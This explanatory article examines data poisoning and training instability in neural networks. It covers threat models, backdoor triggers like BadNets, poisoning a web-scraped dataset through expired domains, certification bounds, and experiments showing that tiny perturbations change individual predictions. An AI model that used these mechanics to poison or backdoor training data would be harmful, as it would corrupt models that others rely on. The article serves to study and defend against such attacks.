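# Training instability and data poisoning: how small changes to training data alter neural networks, and what can be certified

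## Training as a function of its data, and what an adversary may change

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those weights from examples. Data poisoning means deliberately altering some of the examples to change how the trained model behaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

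The subject has grown as training on data that nobody has checked has become more common. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M link to pictures on the web, and some of the linked domains have since expired. *SAGE* (2026) recounts that someone could have controlled 0.01% of such a dataset by buying the right expired domains, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost at about $60. In a dataset of about 400 million images, 0.01% is roughly 40,000 pictures. Whether that many can do any harm depends on how training turns data into weights.

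### From one update to the training map

Each training example is a pair, an input $x$ such as an image and a label $y$ such as "plane". A loss function scores how badly the network does on that pair, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of the weights raises the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

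$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L\big(f(x,\theta(t)),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta(t)$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $f(x,\theta)$ for the network's output, $L$ for the loss, $B_t$ for the batch and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales each step. A run repeats this update many times, usually passing over the whole dataset more than once. Popular variants such as Adam also keep running averages computed from past gradients, but they still update the weights one batch at a time.

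A poisoned example can change the gradients of clean examples at later steps, even in a network with a single weight $\theta$. Suppose the prediction is $\theta x$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$, so the gradient is $(\theta x - y)x$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$ and a batch of two examples, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. Their gradients are $-1$ and $-4$, which average $-2.5$, so the weight moves to $0.25$. If an adversary changes the label of $(2, 2)$ to $-2$, its gradient becomes $+4$, the average becomes $1.5$, and the weight moves to $-0.15$. At the next step, the unaltered example $(1, 1)$ has a gradient of $-1.15$ rather than $-0.75$, because its gradient is evaluated at the current weight.

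Chaining all the updates together gives the training map, a function $M$ that takes a dataset $D$, starting weights $\theta(0)$ and a seed $s$ and returns the trained weights:

$$\theta(T) = M(D, \theta(0), s)$$

The seed is the number that fixes every random choice in the run, most importantly the order of the examples. It usually fixes the starting weights too, but it helps to write them separately because many runs start from an already trained network. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) holds everything except the data constant and writes $\theta = M(D)$. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) adds a function that turns the trained model into a single number, such as its loss on held-out data. Performance is then a function of the training set, and one can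 ask how much it changes when the training set changes slightly.

A small change to the inputs of training can greatly change the resulting network. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that disturbing one weight early in training is enough to make two otherwise identical runs diverge. Such a change does not necessarily make the network worse. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy and still give very different predictions. Distance between weights and loss of performance therefore need separate measurements.

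### Why training is harder to protect than a finished model

In the better-known attack on neural networks, the adversary alters one input at test time, perhaps by making a few invisible changes to its pixels. The weights stay fixed, so the attack affects only the answer to that input. An adversary at training time works indirectly. In the setting studied in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker cannot alter the image whose classification it wants to change, so it has to alter other images that the model trains on. But one altered training example can shift every weight, and therefore change every later prediction.

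This makes proofs much harder. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) points out that certifying one pass of one input through a fixed network is already NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Training involves many such passes, forwards and backwards, over data that the adversary can alter jointly. *MIBP-Cert* (2024), a companion paper by the same researchers, cites a result that computing tight bounds on the final model belongs to a still harder complexity class, even for small networks. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that computing a dataset's exact robustness is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, when the adversary may change only labels and cares about only one test point. They compute lower and upper bounds instead.

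### What the adversary may change

A threat model specifies the set $\mathcal{T}(D)$ of datasets that the adversary can produce from the original dataset $D$. Three such sets are common in the literature on certificates.

The adversary picks at most $n$ examples and changes each input by no more than $\epsilon$ in any coordinate, with a separate limit on changes to the label. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a budget of 1% lets the adversary alter 500 of them, say by at most 8/255 per pixel, which a person would hardly notice. An attack that leaves the labels unchanged is called a clean-label attack, and one that changes only the labels is called label flipping. Numerical labels can also be changed by small amounts. On a dataset of 320 diabetes patients, Sosnin and colleagues computed an attack that shifts 50 of the recorded outcomes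 by up to 0.5 and makes the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

**The adversary may replace up to $n$ examples outright.** The new examples need not be related to the old ones. The buyer of an expired domain can make such replacements, because the server can return any picture. Each replacement need only be a permissible input, such as an image with pixel values in the usual range. The size of the dataset stays the same. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) likewise let their adversary replace examples but not insert or delete any.

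*FullCert* allows every coordinate of every training input to change, by up to 0.001 for a synthetic set of points in the plane and up to 0.0001 for images of handwritten ones and sevens. Lorenz and colleagues call control over all inputs a worst-case assumption, but the changes may also be natural, such as measurement errors. If every instrument in a laboratory is accurate to a known tolerance, and the bound is set to that tolerance, the true dataset is among those the bound allows.

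An adversary who may replace ten examples can do anything that an adversary limited to bounded changes to ten examples can do. But neither an adversary who may replace ten examples nor one who may slightly change every training example can do everything the other can, so a proof against one is not a proof against the other. When Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, a method built for a small number of arbitrary changes, each worked under its own threat model but not under the other's. Rose and Oprea use four numbers to describe what an adversary may change: how many examples change, how far each input moves, how far each label moves, and how far the adversary may also alter the test input, which matters for backdoors.

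### What the adversary wants

A function $J(\theta)$ represents the attack's goal by assigning a harm to the trained weights $\theta$. In an availability attack, also called untargeted or indiscriminate (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*), $J$ is the error on all test data. In NIST's example, an adversary sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter that trains on it starts to block legitimate mail as well. Until recently, such attacks had little effect on neural networks. In a comparison by Engstrom and colleagues, the best earlier attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 91%, while their own lowered it to 78%.

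A targeted attack is meant to change the model's answers to chosen inputs and leave its other answers unchanged. For example, $J$ might equal 1 if the model calls one particular photograph of a plane a frog, and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks of this kind against plane photographs in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and eight trials each. The average success rate was 78.94%, but success at this budget varied widely between targets. In 58.67% of cases the attack worked in all eight trials, and in 17.44% it worked in fewer than 40% of them.

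A backdoor ties the behaviour to a trigger. In BadNets, which NIST names as the earliest backdoor attack, the adversary pastes a small patch onto some training images and relabels them, and the trained classifier then assigns the adversary's class to any image that carries the patch. The adversary has to alter both the training data and the test input. Monitoring only accuracy on clean data will usually catch an availability attack but miss the other two kinds, since a model with a backdoor can be as accurate on ordinary inputs as a clean one.

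### The worst case, and proofs about it

With these pieces the certification problem fits on one line:

$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} J\big(M(\tilde{D})\big)$$

Worst-case harm is the most harm that any permitted dataset can cause after training. A certificate is a proof that this maximum stays below some acceptable level. An attack gives a lower bound on it. For example, finding a poisoned dataset that causes 12 errors proves that the maximum is at least 12. If the best proof guarantees no more than 30 errors, the maximum is between 12 and 30, but the gap alone does not show whether the attack is weak or the proof is loose.

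Nobody can train on every permitted dataset, so most methods reason about the reachable set, meaning all the weights that training could produce. Because the exact set is nearly always too complicated to compute, these methods enclose it in a larger, simpler set. In the one-weight network, suppose the adversary may set the label of the example $(2, 2)$ to anything between $-2$ and $2$. After one step, the weight can lie anywhere from $-0.15$ to $0.25$. Suppose the developer wants to guarantee that the prediction for the input 1 stays below 0.3. This guarantee holds because the prediction equals the weight, which is at most 0.25.

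A method that encloses the reachable weights in the interval from $-0.2$ to $0.28$ proves the guarantee. A method that returns the interval from $-1$ to $1$ is also correct, because the interval contains every reachable weight, but it is too wide to prove the guarantee. Both methods are sound, which means that they never certify anything false. The second is incomplete, because a complete method certifies everything that is true. An interval from $-0.1$ to $0.2$ would be unsound because it leaves out weights that the adversary can reach, even though it looks more precise. An interval from minus a million to a million is correct but vacuous, meaning that it is too wide to be useful.

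Bounds on the effect of poisoning can be vacuous. Sosnin and colleagues built a sound and complete method by encoding the poisoning, training and test in one optimisation problem. With a linear model, 100 training points and an hour per problem, it could prove the exact worst case only for fewer than six flipped labels. In every setting they tried, the older incomplete methods certified 0% of the test points, which they attribute to the small datasets. Those methods proved nothing in these settings, so the 0% is not evidence that an adversary could ruin the model.

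### One seed, and an adversary who knows everything

A certificate that follows a training run step by step requires that run to be specified. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. In the later work on exact certification, each poisoned example also takes the same place in its batch as the example it replaces. These rules separate the effect of changing the data from the effect of reshuffling it, but they also restrict the guarantee to one random seed, so a developer who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate. This restriction matters in practice, since some attacks by Xu and colleagues worked in some trials and not in others, and each trial had a different random starting point. According to *Abstract Gradient Training*, its framework can relax these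 assumptions, but doing so takes more computation and loosens the bounds.

On real hardware, a seed does not fully determine a training run. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition affects the result, and GPUs add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists further causes in the software, such as the automatic selection of algorithms, and cites a finding that flipping one bit of the starting weights can lead to a vastly different model. Developers can force operations to be repeatable within one GPU architecture, but those controls do not work across architectures. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that FullCert's implementation ignores rounding error, but expect the effect to be negligible. That seems plausible for wide bounds, which leave room for small errors, but not for an exact certificate, which leaves none.

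Rose and Oprea instead handle randomness by defining the model's prediction as an average over all the random choices of the learning algorithm, so their guarantee applies to that average and not to any single run.

The other common assumption is that the adversary knows everything about the data, the architecture, the settings and the seed. Few real attackers know that much, but extra knowledge can only help an attacker, so a guarantee against this adversary also covers less informed ones with the same powers. The adversary can only make permitted changes to the data, so the guarantee does not cover someone who tampers with the training code or the random number generator, or who controls $n+1$ examples when the certificate allows for $n$. No certificate proves that the budget is realistic. That judgement depends on where the data came from, and the expired domains show how easily one could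 set the budget too low.

How much harm an adversary can do within a given budget depends on how the training map responds to small changes in the data. If it damps them, modest budgets are harmless and there is some hope of proving it. If it magnifies them, an adversary may be able to change the model a great deal, and an enclosure of the reachable weights may grow too large to prove anything useful. When does a small budget allow a large change in the trained model, and when can a proof rule that out?

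## How a small error grows from one training step to the next

In the one-weight network, one false label opened a gap of −0.4 between the clean and the poisoned weight after a single step. At the second step, the false label adds another −0.4, but the update also shrinks the old gap to 0.75 of its size because the gradient depends on the weight. The new gap is therefore 0.75 · (−0.4) − 0.4 = −0.7. If training continues, the gap settles at −1.6, the difference between the best weight for the altered data, −0.6, and the best weight for the clean data, 1.

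### New error and old error

The same two effects appear in a network of any size. Let $\theta(t)$ be the weights of a clean run and $\theta'(t)$ those of a run on altered data, with the same starting weights and seed, and let $e(t) = \theta'(t) - \theta(t)$ be the gap. Each run subtracts $\eta$ times its own batch gradient, so the gap changes by $-\eta$ times the difference between the two gradients. The gradients differ because the weights differ and because the data differ. If both differences are small, a first-order Taylor expansion separates them:

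$$e(t+1) \approx \big(I - \eta H(t)\big)\, e(t) - \eta\, J(t)\, \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the data, $J(t)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the data, and $H(t)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The term with $J(t)$ is the error added at this step, and it is zero whenever the batch contains no altered example. The term with $H(t)$ is the error from earlier steps, multiplied by a matrix that doesn't depend on the change in the data. If an adversary replaces an example outright, $\delta$ may be too large for the expansion to be accurate. The actual difference between the two examples' gradients then replaces $J(t)\delta$, and the term with $H(t)$ stays the same.

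Both runs start from the same weights, so $e(0) = 0$, and applying the recursion $T$ times gives

$$e(T) \approx -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(I - \eta H(T-1)\big) \cdots \big(I - \eta H(t+1)\big)\, J(t)\, \delta$$

In a run of 1,000 steps, an error that enters at the first step passes through 999 multiplications, and one that enters at the last step passes through none. If the multiplications make errors grow, a poisoned example that causes a tiny disturbance early can change the final network more than one that causes a large disturbance at the end.

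Whether they do depends on curvature. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the matrix $I - \eta H$ reduces to a single number, $1 - \eta\lambda$. The eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction: positive if the loss bends upwards like a bowl, and negative if it bends downwards like the top of a ridge. With a learning rate of 0.1 and constant curvature, the multiplier has these effects:

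| Curvature $\lambda$ | Multiplier $1 - 0.1\lambda$ | Size of an error of 1 after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1 | 13,781 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 13,781 |

Errors shrink when the curvature lies between 0 and $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. Above $2/\eta$, every step overshoots the bottom of the bowl and lands farther from it on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. Gradient descent converges at a learning rate of 0.09 and diverges at 0.11, where each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −1.2.

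A lower learning rate can prevent overshooting but not the growth caused by negative curvature, because $1 - \eta\lambda$ exceeds 1 for every positive $\eta$ when $\lambda$ is negative. The error grows less per step, but training needs more steps to make the same progress. With a curvature of −1, an error grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with about 14,000-fold in 100 steps at 0.1.

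In a real network, the eigenvectors change direction as the weights change, so an error that has grown along one direction may later lie along a direction in which it shrinks. The product of the largest multipliers from each step is an upper limit on how much an earlier error can grow, but the actual growth is often much smaller.

### Two runs that end in opposite minima

One weight is enough to show how far a negligible change can go. Suppose that each of 1,000 training examples is a number $z$ with loss $w^4/4 - w^2/2 - zw$. The average loss is then

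$$L(w) = \frac{w^4}{4} - \frac{w^2}{2} - a\,w$$

where $a$ is the average of the numbers. This loss has two valleys, near $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, with a ridge between them near 0. Let $a$ be 0.000001 in the clean data. An adversary who lowers one of the 1,000 numbers by 0.002 changes $a$ to −0.000001.

Both runs start at $w = 0$ and use the whole dataset at every step, with $\eta = 0.1$. The gradient is $w^3 - w - a$, so the update is

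$$w(t+1) = 1.1\,w(t) - 0.1\,w(t)^3 + 0.1\,a$$

While $w$ is small, the cube is negligible and the solution is $w(t) \approx a\,(1.1^t - 1)$. The two weights stay on opposite sides of zero, and the gap between them grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step. They are at about ±0.0001 after 50 steps and ±0.014 after 100, so the runs still appear to agree. By step 145 they are at about ±0.73, and by step 170 they are within 0.01 of +1 and −1. The curvature there is 2, so each step multiplies a small error by 0.8. Any further small error therefore dies out, and neither run will cross the ridge.

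On the clean data, the two trained weights have losses of −0.250001 and −0.249999, so an adversary who wanted a worse model has gained essentially nothing. But suppose the sign of $w$ decides whether the model classifies a particular photograph as a plane or a frog. An adversary who wanted to change that classification has then succeeded by changing the third decimal place of one number in a thousand. Divergence can therefore let an adversary choose between models that are equally good on average but differ on the targeted input.

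The starting point matters as much as the curvature. If both runs start at 0.01 instead of 0, they end in the same valley despite the same poisoning. The gap between them grows at the same rate as before at first, but both runs leave the ridge within about 50 steps, so the gap never reaches 0.0001. It ends at about 0.000001, half the change in $a$. A small change can alter the outcome only if training passes close enough to a ridge and stays there long enough.

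### What replacing one example can do

A proof needs an upper limit on the multiplier that holds for any weights training might reach. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derived such limits for stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. They wanted to explain why trained models do well on new data, but the measure they used, uniform stability, also applies to data poisoning. A training method is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if replacing any one of its $n$ training examples with any other changes the expected loss on every possible test example by at most $\epsilon$.

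This is substitution with a budget of one. For a budget of $k$ the limit is $k\epsilon$, because replacing $k$ examples is the same as making $k$ single replacements in a row. The expectation averages over the random order of the examples, so the guarantee does not cover an adversary who knows the seed and uses it to pick the example.

The proofs of Hardt and colleagues assume that each example's gradient has length at most $G$ and that, between any two sets of weights, it changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between them. The second assumption, called smoothness, keeps every curvature between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. At each step, both runs draw the same example with probability $1 - 1/n$. When they do, the step scales the existing gap by the multiplier and adds no new error. With probability $1/n$ they draw the replaced example. Each run then moves by at most $\eta_t G$, where $\eta_t$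 is the learning rate at step $t$, so the gap grows by at most $2\eta_t G$.

A convex loss has no negative curvature anywhere. If the learning rate also stays at or below $2/\beta$, the multiplier never exceeds 1 in size, old error cannot grow, and the new error simply adds up:

$$\epsilon \le \frac{2G^2}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t$$

With 50,000 examples, $G = 1$, a constant learning rate of 0.001 and ten passes over the data, the learning rates sum to 500 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, which is a useful guarantee against one bad example. At a budget of 500 examples the limit becomes 10, which is too large to be useful, since a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of only about 2.3. Better analysis cannot lower the limit much without further assumptions, because *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) constructs convex losses and pairs of datasets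 for which the effect of one example does grow in proportion to the sum of the learning rates.

If the curvature is everywhere at least some $\gamma > 0$, each step also shrinks the old error. Hardt and colleagues then obtain $\epsilon \le 2G^2/(\gamma n)$ for a small enough constant learning rate, however long training lasts. The one-weight network at the start behaves this way, and its gap levels off at −1.6.

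Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the multiplier can be as large as $1 + \eta_t\beta$. The theorem for this case requires learning rates that never increase and satisfy $\eta_t \le c/t$ for some constant $c$. Since the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows only logarithmically, the product of the multipliers from step $t_0$ to step $T$ is at most about $(T/t_0)^{\beta c}$, a power of $T$ rather than an exponential. The proof also uses a burn-in period. The two runs are identical until they first draw the replaced example, and the chance that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. By the time an error enters, the learning rate has usually fallen a long way. For a loss between 0 and 1, choosing the best $t_0$ gives

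$$\epsilon \le \frac{1 + 1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,\big(2cG^2\big)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\; T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}$$

With 50,000 examples and 500,000 steps again, and with $G = 1$ and $\beta = 100$, the bound is 0.004 for $c = 0.01$. The network is this stable largely because it barely trains. Its learning rates sum to less than 0.14, so its weights can never move further than 0.14 from where they started. For $c = 0.1$ the bound is 2.9, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

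With a constant learning rate, the worst-case product is $(1 + \eta\beta)^T$. Zhang and colleagues proved that this exponential growth is not an artefact of the method. They built a loss that curves downwards in exactly the direction in which the replaced example differs from the original, and for a loss of this kind the error recursion holds exactly, on average over the order of the examples:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e(t+1)\| = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|e(t)\| + \frac{\eta}{n}\,\|x - x'\|$$

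Here $x$ and $x'$ are the original and the replacement. With $\lambda = -1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, 10,000 steps multiply an early error by a number with 414 digits. No real network drifts that far, because its loss eventually stops falling, as it does at the bottom of the two valleys. But a theorem that assumes only smoothness must also cover losses whose slope steepens forever. Any useful guarantee for constant learning rates must therefore use more information about the network or the data.

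### Lyapunov exponents

Worst-case multipliers describe what could happen. To describe a particular run, researchers borrow the Lyapunov exponent from the theory of dynamical systems. It is the average exponential rate at which an infinitesimally small initial error grows:

$$\Lambda = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{\|e(T)\|}{\|e(0)\|}$$

An error that is multiplied by 1.1 at each step has exponent $\Lambda = \ln 1.1 \approx 0.095$, and one that is multiplied by 0.8 has $\Lambda \approx -0.22$. In a network with many weights, the rate depends on the direction of the initial error, and the largest exponent determines the long-run rate. If that exponent is positive, nearby runs separate exponentially. People often call this chaos, but *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that a positive exponent is necessary for chaos, not sufficient.

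The limit in the definition can be misleading, because training stops after finitely many steps and an early burst of growth has almost no effect on a long average. In the two-valley example with $a = 0.000001$, the average rate is positive at first, turns negative after about 210 steps and tends to −0.22. By step 210 the clean and the poisoned run have long since settled in opposite valleys, although a run with a negative exponent would usually count as stable.

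According to a theorem in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a generic global minimum is locally stable under stochastic gradient descent if its exponent is negative, and not locally stable if its exponent is positive. The theorem is about whether training stays near a minimum once it is there, and doesn't determine which minimum training reaches.

Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, showed how the exponent depends on curvature. Over a single step with learning rate $\eta$, the exponent along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $\ln|1 - \eta\lambda|$. It is positive exactly when $\lambda$, the curvature in that direction, is negative or above $2/\eta$. They call such directions locally chaotic.

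They then tested whether training can work without the locally chaotic directions. At every step they computed the full Hessian and removed from the update every component along such a direction. This is feasible only for very small models, so they used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and a small convolutional network, on 16-by-16-pixel images of digits and clothing. The modified training got stuck at much lower accuracy than ordinary training. When they started removing these components only after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, learning slowed from that point. Almost all the directions they removed had negative curvature, since curvatures above $2/\eta$ hardly ever occurred. Removing every direction of positive curvature instead harmed training only slightly.

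Herrmann and colleagues conclude that locally chaotic behaviour is inherent in training by gradient descent, which is a slightly broader claim than the experiment supports. Besides removing the sensitivity to small errors, the filter prevents all movement along the filtered directions, and those may be the directions in which the loss can fall furthest. In the two-valley example, the filter would hold $w$ at 0 forever, with a loss of 0 instead of −0.25. The weight has to leave the ridge to learn anything, and leaving the ridge magnifies errors. The results are therefore good evidence that networks need to move through regions of negative curvature, but much weaker evidence that the resulting unpredictability is useful.

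Over whole training runs, the exponents in their networks were positive early on and then fell towards zero without becoming negative. Networks whose starting weights differed by a distance of 0.1 kept drifting apart slowly even after accuracy had levelled off. Linear growth plus a random walk fitted this drift well. Performance stayed similar for perturbations of the starting weights up to a size of about 7.5, which is larger than the typical distance of about 6.4 between two independently initialised networks of this kind.

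### Training at the edge of stability

Curvature above $2/\eta$ was rare in those small networks, but it is normal when every step uses the full dataset. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness climbed steadily until it reached $2/\eta = 200$. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, more widely at each step, as expected when the multiplier is below −1. The loss jumped about 215 steps later.

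On a quadratic loss, the swings would have grown without limit. Here the loss soon began falling again, with many small reversals, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. This regime, called the edge of stability, appeared across a range of architectures and tasks. Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run made the sharpness start rising again at once, until it neared the new threshold of 300. Staying well below the threshold is possible but slow. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 in a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, trained with steps so small that they were almost continuous. To keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$ throughout, ordinary training would have needed a learning rate under 0.0009.

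The error recursion cannot explain why the swings stop growing, because it ignores the effect of the swings on the Hessian. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, added the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let $r$ be the displacement along the steepest direction and $k$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form, their equations are

$$r(t+1) \approx -\big(1 + \eta\,k(t)\big)\, r(t), \qquad k(t+1) \approx k(t) + \eta\Big(p - q\,\frac{r(t)^2}{2}\Big)$$

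where $p > 0$ measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and $q > 0$ how strongly the sharpness varies with the weights. While $r$ is small, the sharpness rises. Once $k$ is positive, the swings grow exponentially. When $r$ exceeds $\sqrt{2p/q}$, the bracket turns negative and the sharpness starts to fall, and after it drops below $2/\eta$ the swings die down and the cycle begins again. The same mathematics describes populations of predators and prey. The derivation covers a single unstable direction, and the researchers left the case of several to later work.

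At each step, an error along the steepest direction is therefore multiplied by a number that stays close to −1. If the sharpness is 1% above the threshold, the multiplier is −1.02, and the error grows about sevenfold in 100 steps before the sharpness falls and the error shrinks again. This growth is mild compared with the worst case of the theorems. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) later showed that averaging out the swings makes the path predictable. They derived a differential equation for the averaged path, whose solutions closely matched long training runs of practical networks. Two runs can thus swing out of step, and be some distance apart at any given moment, while following nearly the same averaged path. The derivation is informal and applies only to full-batch training.

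Researchers disagree about whether to call this regime chaotic. Damian and colleagues describe it as "far from being chaotic". *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) reports sensitive dependence on initial conditions at a learning rate of 1, which it places at the edge of stability. This includes a phase in which nearby runs separate exponentially. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) distinguishes two regimes in a three-layer network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. At the edge of stability, the size and sharpness of the trained weights vary almost smoothly with the learning rate. At higher learning rates, they jump unpredictably. If training also uses weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, the final loss depends on the starting weights in a fractal pattern.

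These findings are compatible, since runs can separate during training and still end with similar sharpness. Poisoning can still do harm when sharpness is similar if the predictions differ. A much lower learning rate is not an obvious remedy, because it could slow training. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), networks reached 90% test accuracy fastest near the learning rate at which every starting point began to show exponential sensitivity.

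In training on small batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually settles below $2/\eta$, which probably explains why Herrmann and colleagues saw so little overshooting. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, reaches $2/\eta$ instead. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) observed related behaviour in large language models, with sharpness increasing throughout the training of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Computing the Hessian takes a lot of computation, so *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* replaced it with a simple test of how large a step in the current direction must be to make the loss rise.

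Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied language models with up to 787 million parameters. They froze the curvature at various points in training and simulated the training that would follow. Most checkpoints were at the edge of stability, though the effect disappeared when the learning rate or the batch size was small enough. Every run had negative curvature, for which the multiplier $1 + \eta|\lambda|$ exceeds 1 at every learning rate, so the simulated training always diverged, although the real training remained stable.

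Holding the curvature fixed therefore greatly overstates how much the gap grows over many training steps. Updating $H(t)$ at every step corrects this, but the recursion still holds only while the gap is small. Kwok and colleagues found that the gaps between real runs do not grow exponentially over training, so only experiments can show how far apart two almost identical runs end up.

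## What experiments show about small changes to a training run

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-14, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 twice with every random choice fixed. Before the second run, they changed one starting weight by a single bit, or about 0.0000000005, which is the smallest change a computer can make. After three of the 500 passes over the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. At the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.1%.

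Summers and Dinneen repeated this with 100 networks, changing one bit of a randomly chosen weight in each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points, or about 21 of the 10,000 test images. But any two of the networks disagreed, on average, on about 10.6% of the test images, or roughly 1,060. When everything varied at once (the starting weights, the order of the data, the random crops and flips of the images, and the GPU's arithmetic), the disagreement rose only to 10.7%. Results were similar on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, where the disagreement was 20.6% with one-bit changes and 20.7% when everything varied. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, at 0.30% and 0.56%. In linear classifiers, whose loss is convex, a one-bit change never altered a prediction, but adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable again.

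As in the two-valley example, this is of little use to an adversary who wants to make a classifier less accurate, but it may help one who wants to change its prediction for a particular photograph. Studies of training instability measure changes in weights, individual predictions or overall accuracy, and one of these can change a lot while another barely changes.

### Perturbing one of two identical copies

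Kwok and colleagues studied when training is this sensitive and how large a change it takes. They train a network up to step $t$, copy it, and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy. Both copies then train to the end on the same batches, with the same image augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the copies end up identical.

The design adapts a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues, in which the two copies train on different random batches from step $t$ onwards. The different batches add new error at every step, so the result combines new error with the growth of old error, whereas a single perturbation isolates that growth.

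Kwok and colleagues express the size of a perturbation relative to the size of the network's weights at initialisation, so 0.01 means 1%. Some of their perturbations point in a random direction. Others point along the gradient of an extra batch of training data, as if the network had taken one more training step. They compare the trained copies in four ways:

- The distance between the two sets of weights, $\|\theta - \theta'\|_2$.
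- The loss barrier. Mixing the weights of the two networks in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ gives a third network on the straight line between them. The barrier is the most by which the loss of such a mixture exceeds the same mixture of the two original losses:

$$B(\theta,\theta') = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta') \Big]$$

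- The barrier after reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged but moves the weights, so it can create a barrier between networks that compute the same function.
- The similarity of the networks' internal outputs. A measure called angular CKA takes the outputs of the last block for 1,000 images and compares which images each network treats as alike. It runs from 0 for matching representations to $\pi/2$ for unrelated ones.

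In the two-valley example, the clean run ends near $w = 1$ and the poisoned run near $w = -1$, both with a loss of about −0.25. The loss at the midpoint, $w = 0$, is 0, so the barrier is about 0.25. Kwok and colleagues treat two networks as lying in the same basin if the barrier between them is close to zero.

The main experiments used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, trained for 25,000 steps to about 89% accuracy. At initialisation, changing one weight out of roughly a million produced a barrier, even though the change was well below the noise from GPU arithmetic. The same small perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied after 125 steps, 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial weights produced any barrier.

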